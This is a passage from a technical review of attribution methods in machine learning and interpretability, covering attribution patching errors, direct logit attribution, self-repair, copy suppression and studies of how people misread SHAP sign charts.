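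If a feature pushed the logits one way in 60% of contexts and the exact opposite way in 40%, the first measure would be about 0.04 (the square of 0.2) and the second would be 0.4. Together, the two measures would distinguish a reversal from scattered effects. Hoang and colleagues found few features with a single consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features that help the model copy or match words from the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

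A feature's effects can vary across contexts without switching between helpful and harmful. A feature that helps with copying should promote a different word in each context, but that word may always be the correct one. In one of the matching tasks, removing nine such features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing similarly active features left it at 94% on average. So an attribution for the correct answer could keep the same sign across contexts even if an attribution for any fixed word did not.

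Signs can also cancel within a single case, because a component may help at one position in the text and hurt at another. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used attribution patching to estimate and rank the importance of connections between components of GPT-2 Small. When they let opposite signs cancel across positions, 17% of the top 1% of connections dropped out of that group. Rankings that used the same summing method on different subsets of the data differed by only 4%. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), cancellation removed 7% to 13% of the total absolute score, but 64% to 74% of that score came from the final position, which left less to cancel.

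### Finding the groups

Analysts can look for opposite effects by drawing one curve per case instead of an average curve, but with many cases the plot becomes hard to read and doesn't identify the feature responsible. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, automate the search with a method called GADGET:

1. Calculate how the output responds to each feature in each individual case.
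2. Measure how far these responses differ from their average.
3. Try dividing the cases by the value of some feature, and keep the division that most reduces the differences.
4. Repeat within each part until further divisions bring little improvement.

In a simulated example, the slope for one feature is +3 when another feature is positive and −3 otherwise, so the partial dependence curve is flat. GADGET divided the cases correctly in all 30 runs when the two features had a correlation of up to 0.7. At 0.9, with a neural network, the version based on partial dependence succeeded in 70% of runs, because it gives the network unrealistic combinations of features. The SHAP version succeeded in 97%, and a version that uses only small changes around real cases succeeded in every run.

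The researchers also applied GADGET to a model of hourly bike rentals. On working days, predicted rentals peak at rush hour and fall around midday, and on other days the pattern is reversed. The average curve doesn't show this difference, but splitting the data once, by type of day, removed 88% of the differences between individual responses.

The SHAP version is weaker on more complicated interactions because a Shapley value divides an interaction's effect among the features involved, so each feature's share shrinks as more take part. In a simulation with interactions of up to four features, this version went beyond the first split in only about 10% of runs with one type of model, compared with roughly 90% for the others. Recalculating the SHAP values after each split mostly solved the problem but required more computation. *Effector* (2024), a software package, offers similar regional curves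 and a score for how much each average curve hides.

GADGET looks for any difference in response, even one only in strength, so an overseer still has to compare the signs in the resulting groups. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) searches specifically for opposite signs, but in data about treatments and outcomes. The method first divides people into groups in which the treated and untreated are comparable, which deals with confounders like stone size. It then looks within those groups for subgroups that would do best with opposite treatments. The analyst must make sure that no dividing variable is a collider.

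*Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) splits an average treatment effect into the contributions of the people it helps and the people it harms. In the interaction example these would be 0.6 and 0.4, which an overseer would read very differently from +0.2. The split is hard to estimate for real treatments because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, but an overseer can run a model twice on each case, once at each value of the feature. In the interaction example, testing 100 randomly chosen cases this way would put the share of negative effects at about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points.

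## Gradient estimates of a component's effect

An overseer can find out how one feature affects one case by running the model twice, once with the feature changed. Testing every part of a language model this way takes far longer because each part needs its own run, so researchers often estimate the effects from the model's gradients instead. These estimates can have the wrong sign.

### From patching to a gradient

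Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in one respect. A common test uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". To measure the effect of one attention head, researchers take three steps:

1. Run the model on this sentence and record a score $M$, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".
2. Run it on a second sentence with different names and save the head's activation.
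3. Run the first sentence again with the saved activation in place of the head's own, let the later layers recompute, and record the new score.

If the head's activation is $a$ on the first sentence and $a + \delta$ on the second, its effect is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

A negative effect means that the head's original activation supported "Mary".

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each would need its own version of step 3. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces that step with a gradient:

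$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

Estimating the effect of every component takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. In 2023, Aaquib Syed and colleagues applied the same idea to the connections between components, in a method called edge attribution patching. The formula resembles gradient times input, with the second sentence as the baseline, and it has the same weakness because it uses the slope at only one point.

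### When the estimate has the wrong sign

A Taylor expansion shows what the estimate leaves out:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot \delta}_{\text{estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi}_{\text{error}}.$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes with the activation, and $\Phi$ stands for the higher-order terms. The true effect is the estimate plus the error, so the estimate has the wrong sign exactly when the error has the opposite sign to the estimate and is larger in magnitude.

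Take $M(a) = a - a^2$ and start at $a = 0$, where the slope is 1 and the second derivative is −2.

| Change δ | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 |

For a change of 2, the second-order term is ½ × (−2) × 2², or −4. Adding it to the estimate of +2 gives −2, which is exact because this function has no higher-order terms.

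The estimate also depends on the starting point. Patching in the other direction, from 2 to 0, has a true effect of +2, but the gradient estimate is +6, which has the right sign but is three times too large. The slope halfway between the two points is −1, which gives the correct effect in both directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise found that gradients at the midpoint came closer to the measured effect of patching than gradients at the starting point. But moving one component to its midpoint while the others stay fixed requires a separate run for each component, which removes most of the saving in computation.

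### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation. If an attention head already gives one token nearly all of its attention, a small change makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even though a larger change may still move the attention to another token. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

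The second is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of +0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 1.045, or −0.045. Any overstatement of more than about 5% reverses the sign. The two effects nearly cancel like this when later layers undo most of a component's contribution.

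To find components hidden by cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer. They then average the absolute values of these estimates. In the language model Pythia-12B, this method recovered several neurons that had ranked far too low under the ordinary estimate. For two of the three most serious cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

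This remedy loses the sign, because averaging absolute values leaves only a magnitude. Kramár and colleagues say they set the sign aside to study importance, but they recommend checking the highest-ranked components with activation patching, which would also reveal those components' true signs.

### A reliability score and a correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a score that compares the second-order term with the estimate:

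$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score near zero suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score around 1 or more means that curvature could make its size or sign wrong. The example with a change of 2 has a score of 4/2 = 2. But $M(a) = a + a^2$ has the same score for the same change, and its estimate of +2 has the right sign, since the true effect is +6. An overseer therefore also needs the sign of the second-order term to detect a likely reversal.

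For example, one attention head in GPT-2 had a score of 1.32, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3, but the correction more than doubled the estimate of its effect, from 0.17 to 0.40. The measured effect was 0.77.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of these components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

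Their correction adds the second-order term to the estimate. It requires a second backward pass and took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching on the same model. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The tasks were predicting a name, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and completing a fact.

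| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M), names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The correction worked well for names in most models but made little difference for facts in the larger ones. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for a second-order approximation.

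A second-order correction to a gradient estimate can overshoot and introduce a sign error. For $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$ and a change in $a$ from 0 to 4, the true effect is +0.98 and the gradient estimate is +4, which is too large but has the right sign. The second-order term is −8, so the corrected estimate is −4. Splitting the change into five equal steps and correcting the estimate for each one gives a total of +0.86.

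Zhang and Wang describe calculating the correction for all components together, which takes little computation but includes interactions between components. If $M = ab$ and both activations change from 0 to 1, patching $a$ alone has no effect, but the shared correction gives it +0.5. Correcting each component separately would avoid this, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, that one such calculation took as long as about 15 exact patches. An overseer who doubts the sign of a single component's estimated effect should therefore patch that component.

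### How many signs are wrong

None of these three studies counts sign errors, but their results limit how many there could have been. When an estimate and the true effect have opposite signs, the error is the sum of their sizes, so it exceeds 100% of either one. In the test on Pythia-410M, the figures for the reliability score imply that about 16% of components had errors above 50%. So at most about 16% had the wrong sign, and the actual share was probably lower.

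In the follow-up study, the errors of attribution patching for neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B added up to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total size of all effects, depending on the task. When an estimate has the wrong sign, its error is larger than the neuron's effect, so all neurons with wrong-sign estimates together account for less than 1.8% of the total. But each layer has 14,336 neurons, so the estimates for thousands of neurons with tiny effects could still have the wrong sign.

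These results don't carry over to all components. The 61% error for facts in Gemma-2-9B applies to the most important attention heads, and an error that large could allow many reversals. Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates to work better for small components such as neurons, because the effects of changing a larger component tend to be less linear.

Zhang and colleagues also found that errors on the same prompt often have the same sign. In 43% to 51% of the combinations of prompt and layer they examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign. If every true effect were 0.01 higher than its estimate, for example, all estimates between −0.01 and 0 would have the wrong sign, but no positive estimate would. A slightly negative estimate would then be less trustworthy than a slightly positive one.

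Their method uses this pattern to improve the estimates. It patches 64 neurons chosen from across the range of estimates, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all unpatched neurons. It also patches the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

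### Opposite results from two direct comparisons

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found clear sign errors in π0.5, a robot-control model. They reversed directions in its instructions, such as changing "left" to "right". They then restored the original instruction's activation in one layer at a time and measured the change in the model's error, the difference between its predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

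In four layers, restoring the original activation reduced the error by roughly 0.05 to 0.35, so the measured effect was negative. Attribution patching gave estimates between +0.0002 and +0.0013, which would mean restoring the correct instruction made the prediction slightly worse. Of all the kinds of altered instruction tested, this one had the largest positive effect as estimated by attribution patching.

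Across layers and types of alteration, the estimates for π0.5 correlated only .09 with the measured effects. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to .10, so they weren't the only problem. For a second robot model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the correlation was .95. The researchers patched the same kind of component in both models, so the component's size alone can't explain the difference. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the reversed directions triggered a threshold or saturation effect in π0.5.

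In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), a study of a language model, estimated and measured effects almost always had the same sign. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over a whole turn (one message in a conversation). They then built graphs in which each edge estimates how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later layer. To check an edge, they added a vector of length 1 in the first feature's direction throughout its turn and measured the change in the second feature.

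They did this for the 40 strongest edges in each graph, using 300 conversations and three kinds of autoencoder, for a total of 36,000 interventions. On average, the signs matched for about 100% of the edges. The lowest figure for any graph was 95%, or two wrong signs out of 40.

This study compared estimates and interventions for the same quantity, unlike the one that compared explanations of separate probes with interventions in GPT-2. But the test used a fixed push, which may be much smaller than the change from removing a strongly active feature. In the earlier example of $a - a^2$, adding 0.1 raises the output as the slope predicts, but adding 2 lowers it. The match rate also depends on how many of the strongest effects are positive. If nearly all of them are, always guessing "positive" would do almost as well.

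### Weak edges

The 40 strongest edges are a tiny part of each graph. With four layers and up to 128 active features per layer in each turn, a two-turn conversation can have about 295,000 edges between layers. The result for these 40 can't be extended to the rest, because a smaller error is enough to reverse the sign of a smaller estimate.

Whether weak edges are less reliable depends on why they are weak. For a single activation, the second-order error relative to the estimate is

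$$\frac{\tfrac12 M''\delta^2}{M'\delta} = \frac{M''\,\delta}{2M'}.$$

When an estimate is small because the change $\delta$ is small, this ratio is also small and the sign is probably right, but when it is small because the slope $M'$ is near zero, the ratio can be very large. Saturation and cancellation both produce slopes near zero, and the tiny estimates for π0.5 may have had the same cause.

Evidence from other components gives some reason for caution. In the follow-up study, using the median error of the strongest neurons to correct the other neurons' estimates made those estimates worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, so errors in strong neurons were a poor guide to errors in weaker ones. Zhang and Wang's reliability score was least dependable for the quarter of components with the smallest effects. For the rest, it detected unreliable estimates almost perfectly,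 reaching above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

They also compared estimates with measured effects for about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features in each of two layers of GPT-2. The correlations were at least .9996, but large effects dominate a correlation. In one layer, the average error was about 0.00005, while the comparison included effects as small as 0.00000001. The estimates for many of the weakest features could have had the wrong sign without noticeably lowering the correlation. Patching a random sample of weak features or edges would show how often the estimated sign is wrong.

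### Matching the estimate to the intervention

An estimate can also disagree with an intervention because the two measure different changes to a component's signal. Suppose a connection carries a signal of 5, its average signal is 8, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of signal. Removing the signal changes the output by −5, but replacing it with the average changes the output by +3. Multiplying the gradient by the change in the signal predicts both results exactly. The signs differ because 5 is above zero but below the average, just as moving a baseline past a feature's value reverses its attribution.

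Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much this matters in a neural network whose wiring follows the visual system of a fruit fly. The network has only 604 types of connection, so Dhawan tested every one, in ten trained versions of the network and for two responses to moving patterns. For each test, Dhawan replaced a connection's signal with its average over other films and measured the share of the response that disappeared.

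Edge attribution patching, set up to estimate the effect of removing a connection, had an average rank correlation of .126 with these results. Dhawan adjusted the estimate by subtracting the predicted effect of the replacement signal, which raised the correlation to .872. The unadjusted estimate had a correlation of about .89 with the effects of removing the connections. The gradient was therefore a good approximation, and the low correlation came mainly from comparing it with the wrong intervention.

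Integrated Gradients did worse than the single gradient even after a similar adjustment. Its correlations for the two responses were .57 and .39, compared with .88 and .86 for the single gradient. A likely reason is that its path changed all 604 connections together, whereas each intervention changed only one. Zhang and Wang point out that moving one component at a time along the path recovers that component's patching effect, but they estimate that this would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task in a model with 8 billion parameters.

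The mismatch did much less harm to the search for important connections. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the unadjusted estimate scored 0.93 at identifying the 20 most important ones, and the adjusted estimate scored 0.97. A list of important components can evidently be nearly right even when the estimated effects are not, though Dhawan doesn't count how many signs changed. An overseer who plans to disable a component needs an estimate of the effect of setting it to zero, because the estimated effect of replacing it with its average, or with its value from another prompt, may have the opposite sign.

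## Components whose contributions are undone later in the network

Researchers can calculate a component's direct contribution to a language model's logits exactly, without gradients, because each logit is a sum of the components' contributions. But later components also take that component's output as input, and they can more than cancel its direct contribution. A component can therefore have a large positive attribution for an answer even though removing it would make the answer more likely.

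### Reading off a direct contribution

Direct logit attribution multiplies what a component writes by the output weights, which convert the residual stream into logits. Let $c_i$ be the list of numbers that component $i$ writes, and let $w$ be the output weights for one answer minus those for a rival. As *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out, the first answer's lead over the second is then

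$$\text{lead} = \sum_i \frac{w \cdot c_i}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures the overall size of the residual stream, by which the model divides before it computes the logits. If a head writes (4, 3), the weights are (3, −2) and $\rho$ is 2, the head contributes (12 − 6)/2, or +3. The contributions of all components add up to the lead, so the method has a form of completeness.

Suppose later layers react to this head by lowering the lead by 3.4, and everything else in the model contributes 5. The table shows two ways of removing the head, with $\rho$ held fixed.

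| | Head present | Head removed, later layers frozen | Head removed, later layers recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaction of later layers | −3.4 | −3.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Lead | 4.6 | 1.6 | 5 |

Freezing the later layers isolates the head's direct effect, which is +3. When those layers recompute, the lead rises from 4.6 to 5, so the head's total effect is −0.4. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives an indirect effect of −3.4. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) calculates indirect effects the same way.

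The earlier regression example with a mediator, where the direct effect was −.26 and the total effect was +.10, shows the same kind of conflict. Including the mediator in the regression holds it fixed, just as direct logit attribution keeps the later layers' outputs at their actual values.

A chart of direct contributions doesn't show whether the head caused the −3.4. If an earlier component caused both contributions, removing the head would leave the −3.4 in place and lower the lead by 3. The head's total effect would then be +3 instead of −0.4, but the chart would be the same.

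Direct contributions also favour components near the output. In the model studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, notes that measuring indirect effects requires other methods, such as interventions. The same caution applies to *reward-lens* (2026), a tool that splits up the scores of reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Its documentation calls this attribution "purely observational".

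### Erasure in a small model

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed the output of one attention head through a four-layer language model. At each later point, they measured how much of the head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$, using the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$. In 300 samples of training text, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote to the stream and stayed there until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12.

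Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output, erasing 90.7% of it in the median case. When the researchers hid that output from the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a reaction to the first head.

Erasing 90.7% of a contribution leaves a small remainder with the original sign. But in a quarter of cases the six heads wrote at least 113% of the first head's output in the opposite direction, enough to reverse it. Janiak and colleagues found that the direct contributions of the first head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −.70, and that the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's contribution on average. They didn't count how often the first head's total effect on an answer had the opposite sign to its direct effect.

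Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts for which direct logit attribution gives the first head substantial credit. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text hardly changed its contribution to "bottom", but the same replacement greatly affected the other heads with high attributions. They conclude that the first head made no real contribution to these predictions.

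The choice of baseline could explain this last result more simply. A head that adds the same amount for every prompt has a positive contribution compared with zero, but none compared with its own average. Its positive attribution would therefore be misleading about the prompt's effect even if no later head erased anything. The evidence for erasure is strong, but it comes from one head in one small model.

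### Copy suppression

Some heads regularly oppose what earlier components predict. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain one such head in GPT-2 Small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because the word has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers estimate that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. (These heads are unrelated to suppressor variables.)

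In the sentence about Mary and John from the previous section, the right answer, "Mary", has also already appeared. The head lowers that word's score too, so the head has a negative attribution for "Mary". The head reduces the model's errors across ordinary text, but an overseer who saw only this task might conclude that it makes the model worse.

The size of the negative contribution depends on the heads it opposes. Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When McDougall and colleagues removed them, the two copy-suppressing heads had less to suppress, so their opposition shrank. This reduced opposition made up 39% of the compensation by later heads. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it. With the name movers removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit.

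### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. In experiments that removed heads one at a time in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text, later components on average made up for only part of many heads' direct effects.

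Self-repair varied widely around the average. For the same head, it could be almost absent at one word and larger than the direct effect at another. In the second case, removing the head improved the model's prediction, so the head's total effect was negative even though its direct contribution was positive. Rushing and Nanda show such reversals but don't report how often they happen. For some heads, they found no clear relationship between the direct effect and the result of removing the head.

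Part of the compensation comes from the division by $\rho$. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size amplifies whatever remains. If the amplification factor is $k$ and no later component reacts, the right answer's logit changes by

$$(k-1)\times\text{logit} - k\times\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.2 to an answer's logit of 15, and removing the head amplifies the logits by 2%, then removing it raises the answer's logit by about 0.10 (0.30 − 0.20), even though the head supports the answer. But the amplification also applies to rival answers. If the answer leads its rival by 5 and the head contributes 0.2 to that lead, removing the head lowers the lead by about 0.10, which agrees with the attribution. This is another reason to explain the difference between two logits instead of a single one.

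Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the causes of compensation in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. When the researchers removed the ten heads most important for retrieving an answer, compensation restored 0.97 logits of the answer's lead. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and changes in other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

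*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a further kind of self-repair inside the attention mechanism, which happens because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two words that carry the same information. If an intervention blocks one of them, all the attention shifts to the other, so the head's output changes only when both are blocked.

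The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on word $j$, $a_j$ the score from which the model computes that weight, and $g_j$ the slope of the output logit $z$ with respect to the weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

When the words with substantial weights are equally useful, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero for those words and the gradient nearly vanishes. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. As with weak edges, a small error could reverse the sign of such a gradient.

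The researchers changed the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of blocking several words together, and corrected for rescaling and for double counting where the model multiplies two signals. On a benchmark score that takes signs into account, their method averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next best gradient method. On a score that ignores signs, the two methods did about equally well. They suggest their method may be better at telling supporting components from opposing ones.

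Researchers disagree about whether removing a component brings new components into action or only weakens opposition that was already there. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four language models whether statements were true and identified one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They then gradually changed the signal from these neurons and measured how later components responded.

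Within the normal range, a later component's contribution $E$ to the verdict followed a nearly straight line,

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal and −1 for the signal from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components. For 52 of these it was negative, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma contributed −2.1 in the intact model but +3.9 after the researchers had strongly reversed the main signal. A component's sign can therefore depend on the state of another component.

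These results support the idea that compensation is often a release of existing opposition. But the researchers chose components that write words such as "true" and "false", and they studied only one task in detail. They also tested the name-prediction task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

### Finding the source of arithmetic mistakes

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) compares the direct contributions of components with the effects of removing them, in much larger models. It uses arithmetic solutions in which a model wrote one wrong operator (a plus or minus) and then calculated correctly from there. A positive attribution means that a component supported the operator the model wrote, whether that was a plus or a minus.

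In one set of errors by the model Qwen-2.5-72B, the attention head that ranked first for supporting the wrong operator had a direct contribution of +0.36. In 147 other errors, the researchers then replaced this head's output with its average. The wrong operator's average lead of 5.19 logits fell by only 0.17, and the model never switched to the right operator.

The attribution had the right sign, since removing the head weakened the wrong operator. Removing it corrected no errors, but that isn't evidence against the sign, because removing the full 0.36 would still have left an average lead of almost 5. The overseer might still misjudge the head's importance, because the highest-ranked head can be a minor cause.

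The size of the direct contribution was more misleading in Phi-4, another of the models. Its top head had a direct contribution of +2.89 on the same kind of problem, more than any layer of neurons. Removing it lowered the wrong operator's lead by only 0.46, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. In Gemma-3-27B, direct contributions instead understated the effects of two heads. On calculus problems, both had direct contributions of about zero, but removing one lowered the wrong operator's lead by 0.45 and removing the other raised it by 0.51. These heads affected the output through later layers, so a chart of direct contributions would have shown neither their importance nor their opposite signs.

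Other evidence suggests that the signs of attributions are more reliable than their sizes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a logit back through the network by a related method, compared its results with activation patching on a sample of heads and cases, and the signs matched for every head with a real causal effect. But the method misses suppressive heads, such as the ones that lower "Mary", so this agreement offers little reassurance about the components whose signs are most likely to mislead.

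### Why removal is an imperfect standard

A component can contribute substantially even if removing it has little effect. Suppose an answer scores 1 if either of two heads works and 0 if neither does. Removing both heads lowers the score to 0, but removing either one alone changes nothing, even though each has a Shapley value of one half.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured this redundancy in the name-prediction task. Removing the three name movers changed the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by just 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper also proves that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and effect when removed.

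One solution is to remove each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and check whether its effect is larger without them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. However, an analyst must already know which main components to remove, and the method measures the size of the effect but not its direction.

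Agarwal and colleagues also found redundancy in their arithmetic study. In Qwen, they removed the part of a layer's output that favoured one operator over the other. Removing it from any one of five late layers lowered the wrong operator's lead by at most 0.46 logits. Removing it from all five lowered the lead by 2.52 logits, more than the five separate reductions combined.

Removing a component can also do damage unrelated to its normal role. In Phi-4, the same intervention lowered the wrong operator's lead by 0.19 when applied to five layers chosen for their apparent importance, but by an average of 2.70 when applied to random sets of five layers. Rushing and Nanda warn that an intervention may produce activations that no input could cause and that the model never learned to respond to sensibly. They suggest avoiding replacement with zero, or holding the rescaling fixed.

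Ahmad and colleagues show why zero can be an extreme replacement value for an activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Replacing both with the midpoint, 4, removes the difference between them. Zero is four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation, so later layers receive a greatly exaggerated signal for "false". The straight-line relationship also broke down when the researchers pushed the signal well beyond its normal range.

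Steering experiments often use such extreme values on purpose. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested what sparse autoencoder features do by adding or subtracting twice each feature's highest recorded activation, a strength they chose to make the effects easy to recognise. But these features never have negative activations in normal use, so subtracting twice the maximum creates a state the model would not reach by itself. A clear change in behaviour shows what the feature's direction can do at that strength, but not whether the feature helped produce an ordinary answer.

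Steering can work as intended and still suggest the wrong explanation. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with writing a minus from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. On calculus problems, this changed 21 of 26 wrong minuses into pluses. Across the five models tested, a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minuses. But subtracting the minus direction also changed all 24 minuses that Llama had written correctly. Someone who had tested only the errors might have wrongly concluded that the direction represented the mistake.

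## How overseers read signs and how to check one

A correct attribution can still mislead an overseer who takes it as the answer to a different question. Researchers have studied this by showing explanations to data scientists and to people without technical training.

Two older studies had discouraging results. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use charts from SHAP or an additive model to examine a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. The task contained six common problems. One was that the data recorded education twice, as a label and as a number, and only three participants noticed. The researchers had also changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw that 38 had the strongest positive influence, didn't know why, and decided it made sense.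 On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features look like the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds considered it ready for use.

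*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a regression model. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Seeing the coefficients of a model with two features helped people guess what it would predict, but didn't make them follow it more closely. Some apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for these were much too high. In most of the experiments, people who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct this mistake. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the extra numbers had probably distracted them.

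### Reading a sign as a direction or as advice

Neither of those studies tested whether people understand what a sign means. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about this, all of whom had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each saw a SHAP chart for an applicant named Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit had received a score of 31. All nine could tell whether a feature's current value had raised or lowered the score.

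Four of the nine participants inferred from the sign and size of the bar what would happen if the value increased, which the chart couldn't show. Three also used the signs to decide what Alex should change. One participant said that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". For a feature such as debt, a negative contribution to an approval score usually means that the value is too high, so this advice would be backwards.

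Participants also saw a curve showing how Alex's score would change as one feature varied. All nine read the direction correctly, but they also wrongly took the curve's shape as evidence of the feature's importance. Putting all the explanations on one screen didn't reliably correct the mistakes. Some people kept using the chart they found most intuitive and treated any apparent agreement with the other charts as confirmation.

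The researchers then tested a remedy online with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP charts. Each person answered ten questions, but the chart didn't give enough information to answer six of them. Those six were about the direction of a feature's effect, what the applicant should change, and how the model treats other applicants, and the right answer to each was "cannot tell from this explanation".

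| Help before the test | Recognised unanswerable questions | Answered the other questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| A chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 79.2% |
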